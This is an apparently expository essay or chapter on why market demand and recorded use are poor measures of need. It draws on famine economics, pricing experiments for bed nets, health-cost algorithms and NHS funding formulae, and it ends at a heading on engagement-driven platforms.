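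Defenders of the test argue that a government can redistribute income more cheaply through taxes and benefits than by choosing projects with smaller total gains. They also argue that someone who loses from one project will probably gain from the next. The first argument is good where the government does redistribute. The second is weaker, because the poor make small offers for every project and so are likely to lose repeatedly.

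Analysts can correct the bias with distributional weights, which count a pound gained or lost by a poorer person for more than a pound gained or lost by a richer one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, uses the formula

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, and 1.0 is the logarithmic case. The estimate is uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers comparing costs and benefits at different dates, cites values from 1.0 to 1.5 and adopts 1.0. In the United States, the 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the federal government's guidance on analysing regulations, recommended 1.4.

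| Exponent | Where it comes from | Weight at half the median income | Weight at twice the median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | UK guidance on discounting | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | UK Green Book | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| 1.4 | US Circular A-4, 2023 edition | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | Highest value cited in the UK discounting guidance | 2.8 | 0.35 |

The choice of exponent matters more when incomes are further apart. With an exponent of 1.3, a pound to the person with 10,000 counts about twenty times as much as a pound to the person with 100,000, and the road fails by roughly ten to one. With an exponent of 1.0, it fails by five to one, which is the true ratio if well-being is logarithmic in income.

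HM Treasury requires analysts to show unweighted figures next to weighted ones. It asks for estimates of effects on people's welfare only where redistribution is an aim of the proposal or its effects on different groups are highly significant. Analysts also have to work out who ends up with the benefit, a problem that the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) examines. For example, if a better bus service raises rents along the route, some of the gain goes to landlords, so a weight based on the passengers' incomes is wrong.

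The American version did not last. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, report that the 2023 circular let agencies choose whether to use weights and still required unweighted estimates. It applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025 the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) called for the circular's withdrawal, and in February the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 edition.

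GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4* objected that weights hide a value judgement in the numbers and make it harder for the public to see how officials decide. The objection also applies to unweighted figures, which give every dollar a weight of one. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights treat people equally, because a recorded dollar then stands for the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. Publishing both weighted and unweighted figures, as the British and the short-lived American guidance required, seems a reasonable answer to the worry about transparency.

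Weights have a more basic limit as a way to recover need from demand. They multiply what people offer, so they have no effect on an offer of zero. If the bus driver offers nothing for his tablets because he feels well, no weight will add his need to the total.

### Hunger without demand

Markets don't correct demand for differences in people's ability to pay, so people with nothing to sell can need food desperately without adding to the demand for it. Amartya Sen based his account of famine on this. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he described a person's entitlements as all the combinations of goods they can lawfully obtain. A farmer can eat or sell his crop, a labourer can sell his work, and a barber can sell haircuts. People starve when their entitlements no longer include enough food. A failed harvest can cause this, but so can a fall in wages or a rise in the price of rice, even if the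 country has as much food as before.

Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, in which between two and three million people died. He estimated that the food supply that year was about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. In his account, wartime spending drove up the price of rice while the wages of rural labourers lagged far behind. Landless labourers and fishermen in the countryside died in great numbers because, unlike many workers in Calcutta, they could not buy subsidised rice.

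Critics dispute Sen's supply figures. The economist Peter Bowbrick argued in the 1980s that Sen had misread unreliable crop statistics and missed a serious shortage. The historian Mark Tauger later cited harvest records from rice research stations, which showed that a fungal disease had cut yields severely in 1942. If they are right, Bengal did not have enough food for everyone, and Sen's account explains who starved but not why so many did. Sen never denied that a shortage can cause a famine.

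Whether the critics are right matters a great deal for relief. If food is available, giving hungry people money will bring it to them. If it isn't, the money will mostly raise the price until someone brings in more food. On either view, starving people bought little food, so a grain merchant who judged need by his sales would have concluded that most of the need was in Calcutta.

### What a price selects

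Some health charities and economists argue that a small charge for a subsidised product discourages people who would leave it in a cupboard, so that the product goes to those who will use it or who need it most. Field researchers have tested both parts of this claim in Africa.

*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) reports an experiment with 20 prenatal clinics in a part of western Kenya where people catch malaria all year round. Four clinics served as a comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned the other 16 to offer pregnant women an insecticide-treated bed net either free or for 10, 20 or 40 Kenyan shillings. The highest price, about US$0.60, was only a tenth of what a net cost.

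When nets were free, 99% of the women took one. The share was about 7 percentage points lower at 10 shillings, 17 points lower at 20 and 60 points lower at 40. Cohen and Dupas then sent staff on unannounced visits to a sample of homes to see whether the nets were hanging. Of the women who had a net, 62% said they were using it, and this share did not clearly vary with the price. This result is imprecise because few women had bought nets at 40 shillings.

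The price might have affected use by selecting keener buyers, or by making people use the product because they had paid for it, which economists call a sunk-cost effect. To separate the two, the researchers held a surprise discount lottery for some buyers after those buyers had put their money on the counter. These women had all agreed to the same price but paid different amounts, and the amount paid made no significant difference to use.

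Cohen and Dupas estimate that 65% of pregnant women were protected by one of the nets when the nets were free, against 15% at 40 shillings. The 15% may be too low, because their sample includes all the surveyed women who went without a net but only those buyers whom the researchers had picked for a home visit. Multiplying the share of women who bought a net by the share of buyers who used theirs gives an estimate of 24% to 30%, still less than half the coverage with free nets.

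The researchers tested women's haemoglobin to find out whether price selected those in greater need, because repeated malaria causes anaemia. Women who paid were no sicker than the average client at the comparison clinics, and women who got free nets were somewhat healthier than average. Cohen and Dupas suspect that the free nets brought women back for check-ups while they were still benefiting from the iron tablets from their last visit. Anaemia is an imperfect guide to need, since a net prevents future infections and nearly every pregnant woman in the district was at risk of them. But if nearly all of these women needed a net, sales at 40 shillings missed well over half of the need.

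Buyers also had no reason to pay for the protection their nets gave other people. In an earlier Kenyan trial that Cohen and Dupas describe, households without nets benefited as much as those with them if they lived within 300 metres of a village that had received nets. These effects are thought to be strong only when about half the population is covered, and no known programme that charged for nets had reached that level of coverage.

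In Zambia, a higher price did select for people who would use the product. For *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010), Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sent sellers door to door with a chlorine solution for purifying drinking water at home. They varied the offer price and then gave some buyers an unexpected discount, a design that Cohen and Dupas adopted. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, a 10% higher offer price was associated with 4% more use among buyers. The discounts showed that paying more did not itself make buyers use more, so the higher price worked by putting off people who would not have used the chlorine.

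Higher prices still reduced the total number of households treating their water, because the loss of buyers outweighed the benefit of screening out non-users. J-PAL also reports no evidence that higher prices kept out poorer or less educated families, a better result than the derivation above suggests. Perhaps most families could afford the bottles. But the finding concerns income and schooling, while dirty water harms small children most. A household that uses its chlorine faithfully may value clean water highly without having more illness to prevent.

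The two experiments may have had different results because they tested different products. Cohen and Dupas suggest that pregnant women in malarial areas already value nets highly, so there are few uninterested people for a price to screen out. They also warn that their findings may not apply to unfamiliar products, since Kenyans had seen years of advertising for nets. Neither experiment, though, gives any sign that higher prices selected the people with the most to gain.

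Kremer, Leino and colleagues (2009), in *Spring Cleaning*, studied Kenyan springs where water was free, so they worked out the value of cleaner water to households from how much further people would walk to get it. They randomly chose which springs to protect from contamination first. Protection cut faecal contamination at the spring by 66%. Water in homes improved less because it became contaminated again on the way or in storage, but child diarrhoea still fell by a quarter.

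Households' walking implied that they placed a very low value on preventing diarrhoea and child deaths. J-PAL puts it at about US$0.89 for each case of diarrhoea prevented, or US$2,715 for each child's death prevented if an hour of walking is valued generously. A World Bank summary of the same study gives about $769 per child's life. When asked, households said they would pay around three times as much as their walking implied, which is still far below the value policymakers commonly place on preventing a death.

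The study can't show whether a charge would have selected users or the families in greatest need, because everyone needs water and the researchers did not vary a price. It does show how far demand can fall short of a directly measured benefit. J-PAL considers it unlikely, on anecdotal evidence, that parents failed to see the link between dirty water and diarrhoea. It also raises the possibility that they value their children's health less than outsiders assume. Kremer and colleagues find the low figures consistent with models in which demand for health rises steeply with income. Under that reading, a mother who will not walk an extra half hour each day may care about her child as much as anyone does but not have the time.

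Ability to pay affects what a market would supply. In one study's simulations, landowners who could charge for water would have protected few additional springs at current incomes, and would have used their local monopolies to overcharge. Public investment or vouchers could do better.

### Giving people money

An economist who trusts demand can accept all of this and blame the unequal distribution of money. If everyone had the same income and valued money alike, the marginal utility of money would be the same for everyone, and the person with the most to gain would make the largest offer. This economist would have governments give poor people cash and let them buy what they need, because they know their own circumstances better than officials do and market prices reflect information about costs that no official has. Cohen and Dupas's results give the argument some support. Women who received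 free nets used them, and the researchers concluded that those who did not buy nets probably lacked cash or credit.

An old objection to cash transfers is that poor people will waste the money. Evans and Popova (2017), in *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods*, combined the results of 19 studies from Latin America, Africa and Asia and found that transfers did not raise spending on alcohol and tobacco, and on average lowered it. Programme design may explain part of the fall, since many programmes gave the money to women or told recipients to spend it on their children. The result is still strong evidence against the objection, but it is weaker evidence that demand matches need after a transfer, because a family can avoid alcohol and still leave a child's infection untreated.

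Later trials have measured health directly. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) followed up an experiment in rural Kenya in which a charity gave about US$1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. Infant deaths fell by nearly half. More women gave birth in hospital, and many worked less in the months around the birth. This is what the cash argument predicts, since the mothers had already needed rest and medical care and could now afford them. The gains were greatest for families living near a clinic with a doctor, which suggests that money helps most where useful services are available to buy.

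Results from richer countries are less encouraging. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on an American trial that paid 1,000 people on low incomes US$1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group US$50 a month. Demand for care rose among those paid the larger amount, who used more hospital care and spent about US$20 a month more on medical care. Their stress and hunger eased at first, but the improvement faded, and the researchers found no gain in physical health. Recipients may have had more urgent uses for the money, or they may have needed something other than medical care to improve their health.

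Cash also leaves some of the shortfall even when recipients spend it well. A family deciding whether to buy a mosquito net still has no reason to count the protection it gives the neighbours. Equal incomes also do not make the marginal utility of money equal if people's needs differ. Someone who must pay for a wheelchair and daily care has less left than a healthy person on the same income, so she will offer less for other goods, however much she needs them.

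## Health care use as a measure of health need

Even when care is free, use of a health service may not be a good measure of need, because things other than money can keep people from the care they need. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began to offer treatment without charge in 1948. More than twenty years later, Julian Tudor Hart, a family doctor in a Welsh mining village, argued that the places with the most illness still had the worst care.

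In *The Inverse Care Law*, Tudor Hart (1971) named this pattern, in which good medical care tends to be hardest to get where people need it most. He thought the law was strongest where market forces governed care, and that the NHS had weakened but not abolished it. Doctors who could choose where to work mostly chose middle-class areas. Nearly five times as many family doctors in middle-class areas as in working-class areas could send patients for physiotherapy. Between 1961 and 1967, the share of people in England and Wales living in areas short of doctors doubled, from 17% to 34%.

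Tudor Hart admitted that most of his evidence was not statistical, and his own region, the South Wales valleys, was a partial exception to his argument. Only 4 of its 36 areas were officially short of doctors, because their populations were falling and many local doctors had family nearby.

Complaints were no better a guide to where care was poor. Three times as many middle-class as working-class patients criticised their doctor's waiting room, yet about 80% of surgeries in mainly working-class areas were built before 1900, compared with fewer than half in middle-class areas. If the NHS had used complaints to decide which surgeries to replace, it would have favoured the areas that already had better buildings.

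The social policy scholar Martin Rein had argued that the NHS was already fair because poorer people saw doctors and got referrals more often than richer people did. Tudor Hart replied that heavier use could mean either that people were sicker or that they got more out of the service. Poorer people also died younger, which suggested to him that the gap in illness between rich and poor was wider than the gap in visits. Rein did not accept that death rates were a reliable guide to illness.

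Middle-class patients under 45 saw a doctor 53% less often than working-class patients of the same age, but middle-class patients over 75 went 62% more often than their working-class peers. Tudor Hart inferred that many of the working-class visits before retirement age were for administrative reasons. Researchers could not test this by counting visits. To settle the argument, they would have to measure illness and use of care separately in the same people.

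### An algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Industry estimates suggest that companies and health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments, medicines and costs, but not race. Developers train an algorithm to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, which in this case was the total cost of the patient's care in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile to consider the programme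 for them.

The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, between 2013 and 2015. Cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The two groups differed much more in their health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research on diabetes, the difference in blood sugar alone would imply a death rate about 30% higher for Black patients.

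The amount of care the patients received explains this. The health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses.

Total spending alone would not have shown this. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more, an average of $8,442 a year against $7,540. Without the data on illness, the higher spending would seem to support an argument like Rein's.

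An accurate prediction of cost was therefore bound to be a biased prediction of health. In the notation D = N + W, let D be what a patient's care costs, N what it would cost to meet the patient's needs, and W the gap, which is negative for someone who gets too little. Among patients with the same score,

average N = average D − average W.

Suppose that two groups of patients with the same score each receive an average of $10,000 of care per patient. If the first group gets all the care it needs and the second gets $2,000 too little, their average needs are $10,000 and $12,000. The algorithm predicts cost correctly but gives the same score to groups with different needs. Predicting D more accurately would not fix this problem, which is mismeasurement rather than Goodhart's law.

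Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other obstacles. Poorer patients may live far from a clinic, be unable to leave work or children, or not know when to seek care. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Less of the spending on Black patients went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if illness often went untreated until it became serious.

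To measure how the disparity affected who got help, the researchers simulated a programme without it. They replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the swaps never brought in sicker White patients from below the cut-off. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the disparity was, and a fairer algorithm would probably choose fewer Black patients than the simulation did.

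### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each algorithm.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all avoidable costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
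|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

All three algorithms did reasonably well at finding patients who would be expensive or ill, but the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. A developer who compared the algorithms only on accuracy might have thought that choice unimportant.

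The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is still an imperfect measure of need. It leaves out undiagnosed illness, so it can understate the needs of people who seldom see a doctor. It also measures how ill people are, while the programme is meant to help those who can benefit most. Developers generally assume that the sickest patients will benefit most. The Camden trial found no significant effect on readmissions among very frequent hospital patients, which is a reason to check that assumption.

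The study did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the regulators told the company in a letter on 25 October 2019 to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes them as calling the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

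Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed the algorithm, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". In a statement quoted in a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, it argued that the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide the choice of patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The study had tested how much difference doctors made and found that they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the ones with the worst predicted health.

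Obermeyer's team kept working with the company, without pay, to develop a better label. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Obermeyer also called for developers to audit such products before using them on patients. Another vendor, Milliman (2020), tested two of its own models, which rely on diagnoses, and found no sign of racial bias by the study's definition. But it used Medicare claims, which would not reveal undiagnosed illness.

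In July 2024 New York's financial regulator told insurers to test their AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination. The rules described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* are about whom insurers cover and what they charge, not about choosing patients for extra care.

### How England divides its health budget

According to *The Persistence of the Inverse Care Law*, Tudor Hart came to regret that his phrase had entered the vocabulary without leading to effective action. But the NHS in England does try to match funding to need. It divides most of its budget among regional bodies called integrated care boards, using a formula whose stated aim is equal access for equal need. The formula estimates need mainly from past use of health care.

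NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) explains the calculation, whose largest component covers general hospital care. For each person registered with a family doctor in April 2018, analysts added up the cost of hospital stays, outpatient appointments and emergency visits over the following year. They used a statistical model to find which characteristics predicted those costs. Age and diagnoses from earlier hospital stays mattered most, and the analysts also tested ethnicity, household type, disability benefits and features of the neighbourhood.

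Use also depends on what is available. A person who lives next to a large hospital may go more often than an equally ill person an hour away. The analysts therefore include measures of supply in the model, such as travel times, waiting times and numbers of beds. When they use the model to predict each person's need, they set these measures to the national average for every area, so that an area doesn't lose money just because a shortage of beds led to fewer hospital stays.

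The predictions give a figure for each age group and sex at each family practice. Analysts multiply each figure by the number of patients in that group and add up the results for each board. They make similar calculations for mental health, maternity and other services. The result is a relative measure, so a board with 3% of the estimated need has a target of about 3% of the money, before adjustments for local costs. Budgets move towards the targets gradually so that no area suffers a sudden cut.

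NHS England accepts that a formula based on use will not fully capture unmet needs. It therefore distributes part of each target according to avoidable deaths, which are those that public health measures or timely treatment could have prevented. This part is 10.2% for the boards' core services, 15% for family doctors and 5% for specialised services. The independent committee that advises on the formula said it did not have the evidence to recommend how large these shares should be, so they rest on judgement.

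### How past underuse persists

Adjusting for supply corrects for differences between places, but some groups of patients may get too little care everywhere. *Accounting for unmet need in equitable healthcare resource allocation* (Barr, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026), a research programme funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), describes how this biases the formula. If people with diabetes tend to use too little care and people with cancer too much, the model will underestimate the cost of diabetes and overestimate the cost of cancer.

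Suppose two areas each have 1,000 patients who need £1,000 of care a year. Patients in the first area have a condition for which people everywhere get only £700 of care, while those in the second have a condition for which people get the full £1,000. If the government divided £1.7 million according to need, each area would receive £850,000 and could meet 85% of its needs. A formula fitted to past use would instead give the first area £700,000 and the second £1 million. If each area spends what it receives, the next year's records will again show £700 and £1,000 a patient, so refitting the formula to them would not correct the error.

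Real areas contain a mixture of patients, so the errors partly cancel out. But an underfunded area has a reason not to look for missing patients. If it runs a campaign that brings in more people with diabetes, its costs rise at once, but the extra use won't affect the formula until analysts re-estimate it. The 2026/27 targets for general hospital care still rely on costs from 2018/19.

The formula has one partial safeguard. People from some minority ethnic groups use less care than White people with similar characteristics. Analysts suspect that this reflects unmet need, so they set the effect of ethnicity to zero for these groups when they predict need. This prevents the formula from penalising areas where many people from these groups live, but it does not compensate for the care they have missed.

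### Four corrections

The NIHR-funded team defines a person's need as the cost of all the standard NHS services that could benefit them. The budget is too small to meet every need, so the aim is for each area to be able to meet the same proportion of its need. Barr and colleagues developed four adjustments to bring the formula closer to this aim, using data on the roughly 190 local areas that the NHS then divided England into.

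The responsiveness adjustment re-estimates the formula without the areas that seem poor at matching care to need, then applies the new weights to the whole country. To identify these areas, the team measured how closely each area's spending followed the estimated needs of its residents. The least responsive area spent £453 less than expected on its highest-need patients compared with its lowest-need ones, while the most responsive spent £558 more.

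The effect depends heavily on how many areas analysts drop. When the team dropped a tenth of them, the estimated need for general hospital care changed by less than half a percent, on average, in any group of areas with similar age profiles and deprivation. Dropping a quarter changed it by up to about 2%. For mental health, dropping a quarter raised estimated need by about 4% to 6% in the most deprived fifth of areas and lowered it by 6% to 9% in the least deprived fifth.

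This adjustment is circular, because the needs that spending is supposed to follow come from the existing formula. Barr and colleagues answer that the formula only has to rank the people within an area correctly, even if it gets the size of their needs wrong. But underuse can distort the ranking too. If one group gets too little care everywhere, the formula may rank its members below healthier people, and an area that treated them properly could look unresponsive. More responsive areas tended to perform better on other measures, such as waiting times for treatment, but most of these associations were not statistically significant.

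The longitudinal adjustment uses data on people who move house. If the same people use more hospital care in one area than in another, the difference probably comes from supply, since most of their needs stay the same when they move. The team had records of 57 million patients from 2010 to 2018, of whom 11% had lived in at least two areas. Compared with a national average of £467 per person a year, supply raised use by about £26 in the North West and reduced it by £16 in the South East. The result for London was less stable, as supply seemed to reduce use by £16 in the main analysis but raise it by £17 when the team counted only years in which patients had used a hospital. The records gave no address for people in years when they didn't use a hospital, so the team had to guess where they lived.

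The primary care adjustment adds illnesses that family doctors have recorded. The current hospital formula includes a diagnosis only if a hospital recorded it in the previous two years. In linked records for 12.8 million patients, 78% of diagnoses appeared only in the family doctor's notes. Adding these diagnoses moved estimated need away from London and towards the North East, Yorkshire and the East Midlands. London's estimated need fell by 1.4% to 3.5% and Yorkshire's rose by 1.7% to 5.0%, depending on how the team added the diagnoses. The change made very little difference to the estimates for ethnic groups. NHS England would need linked records for the whole country to use this method.

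All of these methods start from illnesses that somebody has recorded. The underdiagnosis adjustment estimates the unrecorded cases from deaths. In simplified form, if 20 people in a group die in one year of an undiagnosed disease, and the disease kills 2% of those who have it each year, then about 1,000 people in the group had it without a diagnosis. The team applied a fuller version to 11 common conditions, and counted people as undiagnosed if they were diagnosed less than a year before they died. It assumed that each disease is as deadly for undiagnosed people as for those in their first year after diagnosis.

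The estimates then change the cost the formula assigns to each diagnosed case. If the formula allows £500 for a person with diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed only 80% of the people in that group who have it, the allowance for each diagnosed case would rise to £500 ÷ 0.8 = £625. This assumes that undiagnosed cases would cost as much to treat as diagnosed ones. They may cost less, if they tend to be at an earlier stage, or more, because somebody has to find them first.

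By this method, underdiagnosis leaves 32% to 41% of need for the 11 conditions unmet, measured by cost, depending on the area. Because this range is narrow, allocating money by total need would not change most areas' budgets dramatically. The largest gain in an area's budget for these conditions would be 7% and the largest loss 8%. But money would tend to move from the most deprived areas to less deprived ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the inverse care law.

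There are good reasons to doubt this result. The team also used national surveys to estimate underdiagnosis of diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. For the first two, interviewers had measured people's blood sugar or blood pressure and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. The model based on deaths gave an estimate that around 30% of people with high blood pressure were undiagnosed, compared with around 20% from the surveys. For diabetes and depression, the two methods gave different answers about whether underdiagnosis was more common in richer or poorer areas. Barr and colleagues conclude that this adjustment is not ready for use.

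The researchers considered only the responsiveness adjustment ready, and recommended it for the 2025/26 budgets. NHS England reports that it did not change the method for general hospital care for 2026/27. Its advisory committee has set up a group to consider the research.

A more accurate measure of need could also work against the NHS's other aim of reducing inequalities in health. The team estimated that 1% more spending lowers death rates by 0.83% overall. The effect seems to be largest in moderately deprived areas and smaller in the richest and poorest, although the estimates are uncertain and do not come from an experiment. On these figures, dropping the least responsive quarter of areas from the formula would narrow the gap in death rates between rich and poor areas but slightly raise deaths overall, while correcting for underdiagnosis would widen the gap but slightly lower deaths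 overall.

The present adjustment for avoidable deaths is meant both to reduce inequality and to correct for unmet need. Barr and colleagues found no consistent link between avoidable deaths and their own estimates of unmet need. Tudor Hart had already observed that mortality depends more on food, housing and work than on medical care, so an area can have many early deaths without an unusual amount of untreated illness. Barr and colleagues recommend keeping an adjustment based on premature deaths to reduce inequality, and correcting for unmet need separately.

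## Choices that people do not endorse

What people choose can be a poor guide to what they need, even when a lack of money or services doesn't limit their choices. For example, someone might pick up a phone to check the weather, watch videos for forty minutes and wish afterwards that they had stopped after five, but the video site still records forty minutes of demand. People also knowingly choose things that are bad for them because they care more about something else, and join things they dislike because everyone around them has joined.

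### Sen's criticism of revealed preference

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised the habit of inferring people's welfare from their choices. The theory of revealed preference defines utility as higher for whatever a person chooses than for the alternatives. By this definition, anyone who chooses consistently maximises their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a political militant. Sen objected that the theory explains behaviour by preferences that it defines by behaviour.

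The theory rules out inconsistency, such as taking x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday. But Sen pointed out that inconsistency is hard to detect, because people like variety and their tastes change. In later work he described a guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two but would politely leave the last one. Someone who recorded only the guest's choices might call those choices irrational.

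Sen thought the approach assumed too much, because personal welfare may be only one of several considerations behind a choice, and too little, because there are other ways to find out how someone is doing, such as talking to them. He also distinguished two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. If knowing that people are being tortured makes you feel sick, you act from sympathy when you try to stop it, and you feel better if you succeed. If it doesn't make you feel worse but you think it is wrong and are ready to act, you act from commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes him as writing that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

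Suppose a woman with a painful hip saves for an operation, then spends the money on her brother's debts because she believes she owes him this help. She has made no mistake and would do it again. Her spending suggests that she has little use for the operation, but she needs it as much as before.

Sen argued that a single ranking of options can't represent all this, and proposed that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who likes lamb best but wishes they preferred vegetarian food, and who may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. If they order the lamb, they make a choice they do not fully endorse.

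### Setting mistaken choices aside

The woman with the painful hip understood what she was giving up. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) looked for a way to account for people who do not understand their options, while still relying on choices as far as possible. Under their rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice between them depends on circumstances separate from the options themselves, such as timing or which option is the default, the rule does not rank them.

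Bernheim (2016) gives the example of someone who would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the decision is presented. An economist should conclude only that owning the object is worth between $3 and $5 to this person.

Before they apply the rule, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices in which the person misperceived the options. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know traffic comes from the right, and some die. Their choice to step out doesn't show that they preferred to be hit, so an economist should look instead at what visitors do when they notice the traffic.

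Evidence that a choice was a mistake has to come from something other than the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew, the person's later account, or research on the brain. Otherwise, as Bernheim explains, the method is circular, because economists would identify mistakes by their conflict with true preferences and then infer true preferences from the choices that were not mistakes.

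The bus driver with high blood pressure may have left his prescription at the pharmacy because he thought the tablets would help only once he felt ill. If so, the economist should ignore his choice because it rests on a misunderstanding. If he understands the risk and simply hates pills, the economist should count the choice. The method can therefore recover what an informed person would choose, but the driver may still need the tablets even if he knowingly refuses them.

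The method is less help with self-control. Suppose a man decides in the morning to read that evening, but then watches videos instead. One could trust the morning choice because he made it away from temptation, or the evening choice because only then could he feel how much he wanted to relax. Bernheim and Rangel argue that we can't tell from his choices alone which one to trust. Asking him which choice he stands by wouldn't help either, because he would have to answer away from the temptation, just as he did in the morning. They would keep both choices and accept that the result is ambiguous, unless outside evidence discredits one choice. They think such evidence exists for addictive drugs, because cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of how rewarding it will be.

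### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, treat a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, and count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. They ask what happens on a platform whose owners sincerely want to make users happy but can observe only what users do. They compare the owners to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it.

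In the model, a user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Three quantities describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested. The time an item takes would be worth 1 if the user spent it elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self to go on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

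If an item tempts the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested and gains v − 1 from each item. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and impulses do no harm because the reflective self would have continued anyway. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes p/(1 − p) more items on average, and each one wastes time worth 1. Adding the two phases together gives

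expected benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Moreishness therefore lengthens a visit by exactly as much as it reduces the benefit. The reflective self can foresee this and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows the results for v = 1.5.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
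| Holds the user's interest for longer | 13/14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Much more moreish | 9/10 | 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 9/10 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish than that | 9/10 | 17/20 | 0 | 0 |

The platform records only the number of items per visit, so it can't distinguish the second row from the third. If its engineers keep making the content more moreish, visits get longer until the user gains nothing from them. A further small increase makes the user quit without warning, which Kleinberg and colleagues liken to an addict going "cold turkey".

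Tempting content can also be more enjoyable, so moreishness is not always bad. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user's benefit then grows from 5 when p is 0 to 6 when p is 0.5, and falls after that. Visits are longest, at nearly 19 items, when p is just under 0.9, but by then the benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement can therefore be a good guide to welfare for one change in the content and a bad guide for the next. Nobody has to intend the harm. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension that re-ranked posts by how long users looked at them would make the same mistake.

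### Steering the algorithm

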